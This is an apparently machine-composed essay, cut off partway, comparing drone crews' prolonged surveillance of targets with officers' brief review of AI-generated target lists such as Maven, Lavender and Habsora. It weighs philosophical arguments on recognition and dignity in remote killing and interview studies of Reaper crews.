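# Watching a Target for Hours or Checking a Machine-Made List: Recognition in Remote Killing

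## How drone crews watch a target and how officers check a machine-made list

In remote killing, attackers in a war kill people who cannot reach them and whom they know only through cameras, intercepted signals or records. The armed drone has been its best-known weapon for most of this century. A drone crew consists of the pilot, sensor operator and intelligence staff who operate a large armed drone, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, from a distant control station. Crews often practise prolonged observation, watching the same person or place by video for hours, days or weeks before anyone decides to strike. More recently, some militaries have begun using software that sifts phone records, images and other intelligence and proposes people or places to attack, often with a score or rank for each. In list review, an officer checks the entries on this machine-made list before a commander approves an attack.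 Some officers have said that this check took them seconds.

Some drone crews report that watching targets left them with moral injury, which means lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. Definitions vary, and in *The Distance Paradox*, a study of British Reaper crews that draws on 90 interviews, Lee repeats a colleague's warning that nobody has agreed on one. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), by contrast, is a formal diagnosis that clinicians make from symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance and heightened alertness after a trauma.

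The question is whether watching targets for hours made drone crews recognise them as persons, and whether short checks of machine output remove that recognition. Recognising a target here means regarding them as a particular person whose life counts as a reason against killing them.

### The drone crew

A small crew near the runway handles a Reaper's take-off and landing. Between the two, another crew, which may be on another continent, controls the aircraft by satellite. The US Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists a basic crew of a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and an enlisted sensor operator, who works the cameras and guides the weapons. Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* adds a mission coordinator "when required". British crews, who work from Creech in Nevada or RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire, include a mission intelligence coordinator.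 The pilot has joysticks and a keyboard, and some of the screens show text chat with higher command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rise of the Reaper*. The pilot can also speak or type to troops on the ground.

Many other people see the same picture. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists ten pilots, ten sensor operators and ten mission coordinators for 24 hours over one area, plus 30 people to work on the video and 12 on intercepted signals. Commanders and lawyers are also on the call. Many of the American imagery analysts work in a network that has 27 centres and about 6,000 staff, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Intel Net*. Crews work in shifts, so when an air force watches a target for two weeks, whether any one person followed the target throughout depends on the roster.

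The cameras work in daylight colour and in infrared. Lee estimates that at full magnification the view is similar to that from about 100 yards away. One British pilot told Lee that a crew might watch a man for weeks and learn exactly when he ate, drove to the mosque and used the outdoor latrine. The crew also saw him play with his children and help his wife around the compound.

Video still has gaps. A roof hides whatever is under it, and a close view of one man leaves out the next street. In *Employing ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), a 2008 article on how special operations forces used drones in Iraq and Afghanistan, the American officers Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell wrote that full-motion video "can track but not necessarily identify". The feed can also mislead the people watching it. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* describes a 2010 strike on a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan,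 in which the video had not revealed the women and children among the passengers.

The camera shows little ground at once, so someone has to tell the crew where to point it. An informant, a prisoner or an intercepted phone usually supplies this location, which Flynn and colleagues call a start point. From there the aircraft follows the suspect, and analysts note every place he stops and every person he meets. These notes build up into a pattern of life, a record of his routine and contacts that the military uses to identify people and to time a strike. Analysts also learn what is ordinary for a place, so that they can spot what Truthout's *Reaping the Rewards* describes as unusual movement. After enough hours they can pick out a man by his walk, his clothes, his companions or the way he parks. Flynn and colleagues call this "target intimacy" and value it because it makes identification more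 certain, but they don't say whether it also makes anyone hesitate.

This kind of watching took up a lot of aircraft time, and commanders rationed it. The search that ended in the death of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, took more than 600 hours of surveillance. Flynn and colleagues recommend three round-the-clock patrols on one set of targets in the last stages before a raid or strike, and accept that other units will then go without. They complain that conventional forces preferred to spread their aircraft over more targets for less time. Even at the height of the drone wars, then, crews watched the most wanted people for weeks and many others for much less time.

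A commander can also use the routine to decide when to wait. "If women and children are there, you don't hit the target at that time", an American colonel told AFCENT, the air command for US operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan.

Who may order the strike depends on the kind of target. The 2021 edition of the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on an unplanned target into six steps:

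- find a possible target;
- fix it, which means confirming its identity and position;
- track it;
- target it, which covers choosing a weapon, estimating the harm to civilians and getting approval;
- engage it;
- assess the result.

If a strike is already in the day's plan, senior commanders approve the mission and the crew then has authority to fire. If a strike comes up during a flight, the air commander or a deputy in the operations centre may keep that authority, and the crew may have to wait for clearance from a controller elsewhere. Leaked American slides from 2013, which appear in The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations*, show that the president approved some named people as targets. According to the slides, a rule of "near certainty" increased the surveillance work before each strike.

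By Lee's account, British pilots fired perhaps once for every five or six times they began the approval process. But a strike can also be quick. According to the same American doctrine, some targets have to go through all the steps in minutes, and an armed drone that spots a target itself can find and fix it almost at the same moment.

After a missile strike, the drone crew usually keeps watching because someone has to establish whether the attack worked and whether to attack again. The drone is already overhead with fuel to spare, whereas a fast jet often has to leave. Crews therefore see relatives react and people carry the body away, and sometimes they see the funeral. This watching also affects the crews, though nobody intended it to.

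### Relief from the screen: Project Maven

The people who ran this system worried instead that they could not staff prolonged observation. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, set up a team to deal with the problem of too much drone video. The Department of Defense's founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), made the team's first task to field software that would "augment or automate" the processing of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State and so reduce the burden on analysts. The software was to detect objects, classify them and raise alerts. Lieutenant General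 Jack Shanahan, the project's director, said that analysts were staring at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time (AIwire, 2017). In OTH Journal's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), he again named the excess of video as one of the first problems the team took on.

Colonel Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven day to day, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The immediate aim was to detect 38 classes of object. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* quotes Cukor as saying that AI would not be selecting a target "any time soon".

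Hours spent watching are a poor measure of attention, let alone of recognition. In a speech quoted by Pirate Wires, Cameron Stanley, now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described soldiers who watched drone footage for 16 hours a day: "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things." Stanley also said that the Pentagon's first approach failed. The software could identify cars and people well enough, but staff still worked by whiteboard, slides and email, so the Pentagon turned to the whole process from detection to decision. The result was Maven Smart System, a platform that American forces have since used in combat.

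### The machine-made list

Maven Smart System and the Israeli tools Lavender and Habsora (in English, "the Gospel") are decision-support systems, which propose or rank options and leave the formal decision to a human. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish them from autonomous weapons, which pick and attack a target without further human input. An error in a decision-support system harms someone only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so preventing that harm depends on how well people check the system's output.

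The software's input depends on what it looks for. To find objects, a computer-vision model scans satellite or drone images for shapes it has learned from labelled examples. To find people, a program can work from records alone, without anyone having looked at the person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), drawing on press interviews with Israeli analysts, describes Lavender as combining patterns of calls and messages, social media connections and changes of residence into a risk score for each person, and ranking people by it. The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by The Washington Post, adds that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or if their name appeared in Hamas files.

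For a drone crew, "pattern of life" means one man's routine, which the crew learns by following him. In the software that Blanchard and Bruun discuss, the term means a set of data points about a person, who becomes a possible target because those points resemble the data of other suspects.

The Israeli military rejects much of this description. In an official account last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people the army may attack. The IDF says that Habsora suggests physical objects that may have a military use. It says that an analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and a third person, an operational commander, decides whether to strike.

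The best public description of what a reviewer sees on screen is of Maven Smart System. CSIS reports that a possible target appears inside a yellow box on live satellite or drone video. The user can confirm or correct the label, then select the target and compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can also order the attack from the same interface and follow its effects on video. This reviewer sees something of the place, if only briefly, whereas one who works from a score and a file may see no live picture at all.

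In a few seconds, a reviewer can confirm a single obvious feature, such as that the box surrounds a truck and not a shed, or that a name belongs to a man. Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, that an intelligence officer spent about 20 seconds on each person, just to make sure the target was male. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify such accounts, whose sources are anonymous. The IDF's written procedure requires more than this, but it is weak evidence of what tired officers did in a given week.

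In a few minutes, a reviewer could open the file and check whether the phone still belongs to the same person or whether the address is current. To examine why the software gave a high score, and whether an innocent person could produce the same data, the reviewer would have to go back to the raw intelligence, which takes more than 20 seconds.

Short checks also make automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Blanchard and Bruun count this bias among the main risks of these systems because it can lead reviewers to passively approve the machine's advice.

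### Finding, verifying and watching

Watching a target and checking a machine-made list are different jobs, rather than an old and a new way of doing the same one. The person who checks the list is often an intelligence officer who will never fly the aircraft or release the weapon. Once the commander has approved an entry, its coordinates go to whichever unit can reach the target. That unit may well be a drone crew, which may then watch the target for hours. American doctrine gives the example of a building that becomes a target only when a particular person enters, so someone must keep watching it.

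Many entries on a machine-made list are not people. Habsora proposes targets such as buildings and tunnels, so the question of whether a reviewer recognises the target as a person does not arise. People inside or nearby are counted in an estimate of civilian harm. In Gaza, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary, software helped produce that estimate from drone footage and the number of phones in contact with nearby cell towers.

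A military can shorten the time it spends finding, verifying or watching a target without changing the time it spends on the other two. Finding means picking out a candidate. Verifying means establishing that the candidate is who or what the intelligence suggests, and that it is a lawful target. Watching means keeping the target in view up to the strike and after it.

Software mostly shortens the search for targets. A former Israeli military leader said that image recognition cut a week's search for signs of buried rocket launchers and new tunnels to 30 minutes, but that saving doesn't force anyone to verify targets faster. An army could use the time saved for more careful checks, which is roughly what the IDF says its tools are for. If officers verified targets in 20 seconds, someone either chose to let them or needed more targets than careful checking could supply. Watching was already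 declining long before anyone had a machine-made list. Lee points to the Storm Shadow cruise missile, which the Royal Air Force had acquired by 2003. A crew can fire it from more than 500 kilometres away without ever seeing the target.

The 600 hours of the Zarqawi search are 108,000 times as long as the 20 seconds Abraham's source spent on verification. But most of those 600 hours went into finding al-Zarqawi by following a network of other people, while the 20 seconds leave out however many months of phone records lay behind the entry. A fair comparison would cover only how long somebody looked at the person after he had become a candidate for killing, and what they could see of him.

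Watching a target does not always involve a picture. "Where's Daddy?", another Israeli system, reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place, such as the family home. The system may track the phone for days without anyone having to see the man who carries it.

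## What it means to recognise a person one is about to kill

Software that follows a man's phone for days and a crew that watches him for days both establish where he is. The worry about machine-made lists is that only the crew also gets to know him as somebody. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. Prolonged observation led drone crews to recognise their targets as persons.
2. Attackers owe this recognition to the people they kill, or it has moral value for some other reason.
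3. List review removes it.
4. So list review wrongs the people on the list, or at least loses something of value.

The premises about crews and list review are empirical, so interviews, records and experiments can count for or against them. The premise that attackers owe recognition is moral, and no survey of crews could settle it. The word "removes" also implies a comparison, because a short check can only remove recognition from a killing that would otherwise have had it. Commanders reserved weeks of surveillance for the most wanted people, so many of the people on a long list would never have been watched that way. The alternative for them may have been a bomb on a map reference, or no attack at all.

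The moral premise also contains two claims. If attackers owe recognition to the target, a hasty approval wrongs him even when he is a lawful target, the strike hits nobody else and he never learns how it was approved. If recognition is valuable only because it prevents mistakes, a better database might prevent them just as well.

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about why a killer would owe the target recognition. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, describes a report for the Heinrich Böll Foundation that separates two starting points, the killer's duty to take a life only on a considered human judgement and the target's right to some chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. The target's right is rather hard to satisfy with drones too, because a man under a Reaper can hardly appeal to a crew he doesn't know is there, however long it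 watches him.

### Seeing a life, weighing it and judging the individual

"Recognition" covers at least three things, and an attacker can do one without the others.

An attacker can recognise the target as a human being with a life. This depends on seeing the person do something ordinary, and may take only a moment. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020), a critical survey of arguments about dignity and autonomous weapons, mentions the "naked soldier", an enemy whom soldiers might spare because he poses no immediate threat. An hour of video of a parked truck shows less of the driver's life than ten seconds of him lifting a child out of the cab. A phone location or a risk score shows no such moment, although an imaginative reviewer could picture the person's life from the file behind the score. The main evidence of recognition is how attackers talk about the target afterwards, for example whether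 they mention his children or give him a name.

An attacker can also treat the target's life as a reason against killing. He can see that life in detail without doing this, just as a burglar can study a family's habits without treating them as a reason not to steal. Weighing a life takes hardly any time and little knowledge of the individual. During the Confederate evacuation of Richmond in the American Civil War, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant watched enemy troops escape across a bridge and held back his artillery. As far as anyone knows, he could not have named any of them, but he later explained that he "had not the heart" to fire on beaten men in flight, and that he hoped to capture them soon.

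Weighing does need an opportunity to stop. Its signs are actions that put the attacker at some disadvantage, such as asking for another check, waiting longer or breaking off a strike. Even these are ambiguous. A pilot may hesitate because he doubts the weapon, and a crew that breaks off when children appear may simply be following the commander's rule. The clearest sign would be a crew persuading the commander to call off a strike that he wanted and the rules allowed.

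Finally, an attacker can judge the individual on his own conduct. The law requires little such judgment when the enemy wears a uniform, because soldiers may attack enemy soldiers for their status alone. When a man is at home in civilian clothes, someone has to work out from his behaviour whether he is a fighter. Sharkey summarises guidelines from the International Committee of the Red Cross that allow an attack on a civilian for taking part in a conflict only if his actions do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and are intended to help one side against the other.

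The answers to such questions are seldom in video. They are more often in intercepted calls, informants' reports and old records, so judging a person takes hours or days of reading. A careful analyst who never sees the man could judge him more fairly than a crew that has grown fond of him. Signs of fair judgment would be written reasons, demands for a second source, and list entries that a reviewer rejects because the evidence about that person is thin.

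Guilt after a strike doesn't clearly show whether the attacker recognised the target as a person beforehand. It may begin only when the camera shows what the missile did, and *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* connects the risk of moral injury with seeing those effects. An attacker who feels no guilt may still have weighed the target's life properly and decided that the killing was justified.

### The face on the screen

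Many critics of drones expected the distance to make killing easy for crews. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, makes this case before revising it. He starts from Aristotle's view that a person is fully responsible for an act only if he knows what he is doing. Two men fighting hand to hand have much of this knowledge because they see each other's eyes and hear each other breathe. Coeckelbergh reads the history of weapons, from the thrown stone to the bomber, as a gradual loss of that knowledge, since the distance that keeps a fighter safe also spares him the sight of the person he kills.

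He relies on Dave Grossman's *On Killing* (1995) for the psychology, which argues that killing gets harder as the victim gets closer. For the ethics, he draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that seeing another person's vulnerable face places a demand on us not to kill them. The crew of the Enola Gay, which dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, saw a mushroom cloud but no faces. A drone pilot seems to be even further away. The target appears on his screen as a dot or a piece of data, and it has become something to kill before he has had a chance to feel anything about it.

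Better cameras can make drone crews feel less distant from the people they watch. Crews spend most of their time on surveillance, and they can zoom in on people and follow what they do. Coeckelbergh thinks that crews then imagine these people's lives and piece together stories about them, which he calls "empathic bridging". He quotes an American colonel who flew Reapers: "I see mothers with children, I see fathers with children". The cameras were meant for finding and following targets, and Coeckelbergh regards the empathy as an accidental "hacking" of a technology that otherwise creates distance.

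His evidence is a handful of press interviews with crews, and he asks for proper fieldwork. He also accepts that empathic bridging does not generally stop crews from killing. He therefore gives a fair reason to think that crews saw their targets as people, but a weaker one to think that they weighed the value of those people's lives. Empathy also does not show whether crews judged their targets correctly. The account he revises, in which the target appears as data, describes list review better than it described Reaper operations.

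In *A Theory of the Drone*, the French philosopher Chamayou (2015) interprets the same hours of surveillance as a hunt. His earlier essay, *The manhunt doctrine*, contrasts hunting with duelling. Two duellists must confront each other, whereas a hunter advances and his prey flees or hides. A good hunter learns his prey's habits very well in order to kill it.

On this view, a pattern of life is what a hunter knows about his prey. Analysts combine records of a man's contacts, movements and hours, as if merging Facebook, Google Maps and an Outlook calendar. They predict where he will be and treat any change in his routine as suspicious. Once the file is thick enough, Chamayou writes, it becomes "a death warrant". In a signature strike, the attackers may not know the man's name, and fire because his behaviour matches a pattern they associate with militants. When Chamayou wrote, most strikes appeared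 to him to be of this kind.

He gives two examples of observation that went wrong. In March 2011 an American strike at Datta Khel in Pakistan killed an estimated 19 to 30 civilians. They had met for a jirga, a traditional assembly, to settle a local dispute, and from the air the meeting looked like a gathering of militants. In September 2010 missiles in Afghanistan killed Zabet Amanullah, who was working on an election campaign, and nine other people. Analysts had focused on SIM cards and call networks. Special forces troops later told the journalist Kate Clark that they had been targeting the phones, not the name.

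Society and Space's *Drone Theory by Gregoire Chamayou* objects that the hunting account turns manhunting into the sole model, and even the cause, of modern state killing. Jeangène Vilmer (2014), in *An Ideology of the Drone*, asks whether drone warfare is a manhunt or just a tactic that states can use for good or bad ends. Chamayou and Coeckelbergh could both be right, since a commander can send a crew to hunt a man and the crew can come to pity him during the hunt. But Chamayou does show that recognition doesn't simply follow from hours of watching, because someone who watches for a chance to strike may learn everything about a man's day and never ask whether he should die.

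### Respect for an enemy

Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel to explain why an attacker owes recognition even to an enemy he may lawfully kill. Nagel argued that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be aimed at him "as a subject" and must express an attitude to him, not just to the situation. Killing can meet this standard, but the attacker must acknowledge the features that make his target a combatant, and so accept that without them the target would have a right not to be attacked.

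An autonomous weapon seems to rule out recognising the target, because in a sense nobody decides that this man should die. Sparrow then raises an objection to his own argument. Perhaps the robot is only a tool, and the relationship that matters is between the target and the officer who uses it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates probably doesn't know whom she will kill either, and a soldier who lays a mine cannot know. If they can still respect the people they kill, the officer who launches a robot can too.

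Sparrow therefore bases his argument on convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the corpse feels nothing. What counts as mutilation depends partly on what people at the time take the act to mean. Surveys found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and Sparrow argues that in a society with this attitude, sending one expresses disrespect for the enemy's humanity. He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer".

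In list review somebody does decide, so Nagel's standard applies to how he decides. The standard sets no minimum time. A soldier who sees a uniformed enemy aiming a mortar can meet it in two seconds. The officer in Abraham's report, who spent about 20 seconds making sure that the target was male, does not meet it, because being male does not make someone a combatant. Spending an hour on the same check would not have helped. The officer could answer that he accepted the software's finding on everything else, as he would accept a colleague's. That is a decent answer if he has grounds to trust the software and some way of noticing when it is wrong.

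Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, focus more on what a system of killing does to the people who work in it. They compare autonomous weapons with colonial wars, the Nazi camps and the American "body count" in Vietnam, but deny that these are morally equivalent. In each case officials sorted people into a category, divided responsibility among many people and killed by routine. The category hid differences between individuals, including those that would have shown that some should not have been targets.

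To explain what happens to the killers, Renic and Schwarz use three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973, each of which weakens moral restraint. Under authorisation, a superior's approval replaces one's own judgement. Under routinisation, people have so few decisions to make that the moral question hardly comes up, and they concentrate on the details of the task. Dehumanisation excludes the victims from the group to whom morality applies. Routinisation fits list review best, because an officer who works through one entry after another has a procedure to finish and few moments when a doubt would naturally occur to him. Renic and Schwarz want to keep such moments, and cite John Emery's phrase for them, "meaningful inefficiencies".

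Renic and Schwarz also report testimony against the idea that following a person brings recognition. An American intelligence source told The Intercept that the special operations community saw the people it hunted with drones as having no rights and no dignity. The source said that staff who had followed a target for long enough stopped using his name, and he became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning an identifier such as a phone number. In a footnote, Renic and Schwarz say that this dehumanisation worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many other accounts describe drone crews' intimacy with their targets. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but it suggests that people with different jobs in the same programme may have differed in whether they recognised a target. A witness's job therefore matters as much as how long he followed the man.

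### Doubts about dignity

Sharkey, a computer scientist, wants a ban on autonomous weapons but advises campaigners not to rest their case on dignity, because people mean too many different things by the word and because other weapons, and perhaps war itself, also violate dignity. She prefers to argue that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, an argument that depends on how good the machines are. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose objections she discusses, would reserve the word for violations of a few basic rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. A man loses a great deal when an officer approves an attack on him in 20 seconds, but it is hard to say that the speed of the decision humiliates him.

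Zając argues that a soldier has a right to be treated in a certain way, but no right to be thought of in a certain way. The law of war defines that treatment. It forbids needless killing and needless suffering, and protects him once he surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight. If soldiers could rightly fire only when they grasped the full value of the life they were about to end, almost every soldier who ever fought on the right side of a war would have failed that test, and no court could check. Zając also thinks that the relationship Nagel describes between attacker and target is missing from nearly all modern combat.

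Zając does not refute one argument from dignity, which is that a machine cannot show mercy, since it will not spare someone the rules allow it to kill. But mercy may harm other people. The men Grant spared at the bridge fought his soldiers through the following week. Zając suspects that when low-ranking soldiers in a just war spare enemy fighters, they do more harm than good on average. He makes some allowance for children and for people forced to fight.

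All of this assumes that the attacker already obeys the law. If an officer approves an attack on a man in civilian clothes without establishing that he is a fighter, Zając can call that a breach of the law without appealing to dignity. His objection is a serious challenge to the claim that attackers owe it to their targets to see and weigh their lives. It doesn't weaken the duty to judge the individual, because the law requires much the same thing.

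His own example of child soldiers also shows what a short check can miss. He retells a story from Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) about a small unit watching a village when the Taliban used a six-year-old as a spotter. The soldiers would not consider killing the child, although this put them and their mission at risk. A reviewer with only a phone number and a score might not have known the spotter's age.

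The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's article *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) argues that a machine does not really decide to kill anyone, since humans have chosen which kinds of people and objects it will attack. Soldiers already fire into places without knowing who is there, a practice called reconnaissance by fire. People in combat are also subject to many biases. Heller writes that in obeying the law of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". Anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on principle must reject them even if they would kill fewer civilians.

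In a 2025 reply, Schwarz and Renic argue that a soldier who fires blindly still understands what it means to kill a human being, whereas a machine has only a different kind of knowledge, that of the target's characteristics. They also doubt that machines will perform as well as Heller hopes, and accuse him of trusting companies' promotional figures. Only the dispute about performance will change with the technology. The point about understanding is hard to apply to list review, because the reviewer is a human being who knows what killing is. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that an officer using an American system could approve 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept'". An officer working at that pace may not be using the understanding he has, but how much he uses it is a matter of degree and has to be shown by evidence.

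### Weapons that never involved watching

Artillery crews and high-altitude bombers killed enormous numbers of people in the twentieth century without watching any of them. Derek Gregory, a geographer who defends Chamayou on other points, agrees with Jeangène Vilmer in *Ideology of the drone* that the history of modern war is one of killing from ever greater distances. This makes prolonged observation look like a brief exception. An officer who reads a man's file for 20 seconds gives him more attention than a gunner gives an enemy soldier he fires at unseen. If the gunner did not wrong the soldier, it is hard to see how the officer's brief check wrongs the man.

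One could accept that the gunner did wrong too. Sparrow notes that comparing robots with mines and cruise missiles may leave people more uncomfortable about the mines and missiles. But anyone who condemns the gunner is objecting to most of modern war, of which list review is only a small part.

A better reply is that withholding attention differs from being unable to give it. A doctor who sets a broken leg by feel has done nothing wrong if there is no X-ray machine within 200 miles, but has been careless if there is one in the next room, even if the leg heals. Sparrow uses a similar principle in another context when he writes that we can demand that soldiers never deliberately attack civilians because they have "both the power and the freedom not to". His point about convention also supports this reply, because once people know that an army could have looked, they may take its failure to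 look as contempt, which they would not have done in 1916.

This reply has limits. A reviewer with several hundred names to check in a shift cannot spend an hour on each, so whoever set the quota is withholding the attention. No army can watch everybody either, which is why commanders rationed their drones. And if having a camera creates a duty to look, an army could escape that duty by buying weapons without one, like the Storm Shadow missile that Lee describes. The choice of weapon would then need the same scrutiny as the choice of target.

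The comparison with artillery also fails because the reasons for the attacks differ. A gunner shells a trench because of what the trench is, and that reason applies to whoever is in it. An army that picks out one man and bombs his house does so because of something about him, such as his command of a rocket unit. If that claim is false, nothing justifies the attack, so somebody must have examined it beforehand. This is a strong argument for judging the individual, but it does not support the idea that someone must also have watched him play with his children.

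### The case for detachment

Recognition might even be undesirable if feeling for a target comes with the other feelings people have in war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose arguments Sparrow sets out at length, hopes that machines will behave better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger. Machines also have no life to protect, so they can take risks to confirm a target before firing. Someone could defend a quick, unemotional review of a machine-made list on similar grounds.

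*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* makes the defence more specific with the case of an officer who must capture a position and can send either soldiers who are likely to attack civilians or machines that distinguish civilians from combatants much more reliably. The paper grants, for the sake of argument, that killing by machine expresses contempt for the enemy's soldiers, but concludes that the officer should still send the machines, because failing to protect civilians is a far graver offence against dignity than expressing contempt. By the same reasoning, if list review spared more civilians than the alternative, a commander ought to prefer it, however little attention the targets received.

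The argument depends mostly on the paper's assumption that its machines are accurate, and a real list would have to be shown to be accurate. Renic and Schwarz also object that anger explains only some of the worst things people have done in war. They quote the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who thought that "cold violence" should disturb us "far more than the beast of rage in man". In Vietnam, the demand for a high body count gave American troops a reason to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and setting that demand did not require anger.

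Research by Larry Lewis attributes close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. A calmer officer would make many of the same mistakes. Better information, from software or from watching longer, might prevent them. Lewis's figure therefore supports the case for accuracy but is little evidence for or against the value of feeling.

The argument is also weaker for people who kill from an office than for infantry. A soldier on patrol may be terrified, and may have lost a friend that morning. Drone crews and list reviewers both work in safe rooms, so replacing one with the other removes little fear. People in offices can still be angry, especially after an attack on their own country. But someone who has to work through a man's file and write down why he should die has more moments when his anger might fade than someone who has to press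 a button.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that machines would spare military personnel the burden of killing and the risk of moral injury that comes with it. That would be a real benefit, but a reviewer may feel no guilt either because he did nothing wrong or because he does not know what he did.

### Whether an institution can recognise anyone

In drone crews and targeting offices, knowledge of a target is divided among several people. An analyst knows the phone records, a pilot knows the compound and a lawyer knows the rule. Coeckelbergh asks who is responsible for the knowledge that somebody is a target when it is spread over such a network, but leaves the question open. Zając suggests part of an answer. He writes that the people who make the rules must fully appreciate the value of life, but those who follow them need not. On that view, an institution could recognise its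 targets very well even if the officer acting for it approves an entry in 20 seconds.

Rules can most plausibly replace recognition in weighing lives. A limit on civilian deaths, or a requirement of near certainty, gives lives weight whoever is on duty and however bored they are. But someone writes the rule in advance for a category of people, such as civilians or children, and it covers only the situations the writer thought of.

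An institution can also judge an individual. Courts do this with evidence that many people have collected, but they require a judge or jury to hear the whole case before the verdict. The IDF's written procedure, which involves an analyst, an intelligence officer and an operational commander in turn, could work the same way if one of them had to put the whole case together. Otherwise, each might assume that one of the others has checked.

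An institution cannot easily divide the task of seeing a person's life between its staff and its databases. A database may record a man's limp, his four children and the time he walks them to school, but if no one reads the entry, no one in the institution has seen him.

A practical test is whether someone with the power to stop the strike can learn facts about the particular target, and whether that person ever does stop one. Rejections are easier to measure than feelings, but their number means little without the list's error rate. Reviewers who approve everything on a perfect list make no mistakes. If the list is wrong about one person in ten and reviewers reject one entry in a thousand, they approve at least 99 of every 100 wrong entries.

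## Interviews and fieldwork with drone crews

Three studies asked drone crews at length whether they recognised the people they watched. Together, the studies cover about 220 people who worked on American and British drones. Most of them described strong reactions to killing, but it is much less clear whether these reactions were related to how long they had watched the target.

### Whom the researchers met, and how

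Lee was an RAF chaplain before he became an academic. In Brookman-Byrne's interview *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies* (2020), he calls himself a "cautious advocate" of military drones. In 2014 the RAF let him give its Reaper crews a written questionnaire, and 25 people sent back 40,000 words. Between 2016 and 2018 he sat behind crews on missions and interviewed 45 serving crew members, 21 former ones, and 24 spouses and partners. The partners were a useful check on what crew members said about themselves. Only a handful of crew members claimed the work hadn't affected them, and the spouses of two of them laughed at the claim.

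Joseph Campo, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, had flown the Reaper and its smaller predecessor, the Predator, before he wrote a thesis on how their crews respond to killing. In 2014 he interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed someone with a drone. The interviews were private and anonymous and took 50 minutes on average. He wrote notes by hand because most of the squadrons restricted electronic devices. The interviewees were volunteers, though Campo thinks that who came depended mostly on who could get away from work for an hour. He had no access to people who had stopped flying because of severe psychological trauma. A psychologist at Creech put their number at fewer than ten in four years. A bigger worry may be that Campo was a senior officer asking people junior to him about their feelings in their own squadron's offices, so a sensor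 operator who had grown fond of a Taliban commander might well have kept it to himself.

For *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*, the management researchers Rauch and Ansari read the personal diaries of 43 people in the US Air Force's drone programme and interviewed the diarists off base. The diarists had written for themselves, and the air force had no access to the diaries, so the study came closer to what crews say when no officer is listening. Rauch and Ansari met the first diarists on a military base in South Asia, and those diarists encouraged colleagues to take part. The method has its own bias, since people who keep diaries may brood more than people who don't, and they may recommend friends who feel as they do.

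All three studies rely partly on memory. Campo's interviewees could replay the video of their strikes, which would have helped them recall what happened but not how they felt at the time. None of the studies includes a comparison group of officers who approved targets from a machine-made list, so the interviews cannot show that these officers recognise fewer targets than drone crews do.

### From the first sighting to the funeral

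*We watched his whole life unfold. . .Then you watch the death* (Huntington and Eckert, 2022) opens with an operator whose crew watched a man for days, weeks and even months, and saw him play with his children. Then one day, the operator says, "when all parameters are met, you kill him". Huntington and Eckert argue that drone warfare "trades space for time". Distance protects the crew from enemy fire, but the hours of watching before and after the shot keep them in contact with the target. In their view, this offsets much of the dehumanising effect that earlier writers expected distance to have.

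Lee makes a similar point with his "distance paradox". Reaper crews are farther from the people they kill than any aircrew before them, yet they see those people about as well as First World War fighter pilots saw each other's aircraft. His example is James McCudden, a British ace who shot down a German two-seater from about 100 yards in January 1918. McCudden then watched it fall from perhaps three kilometres up, and wrote about the wreckage rather than the two men in it. A Reaper crew sees what happens after the shot more closely than McCudden did.

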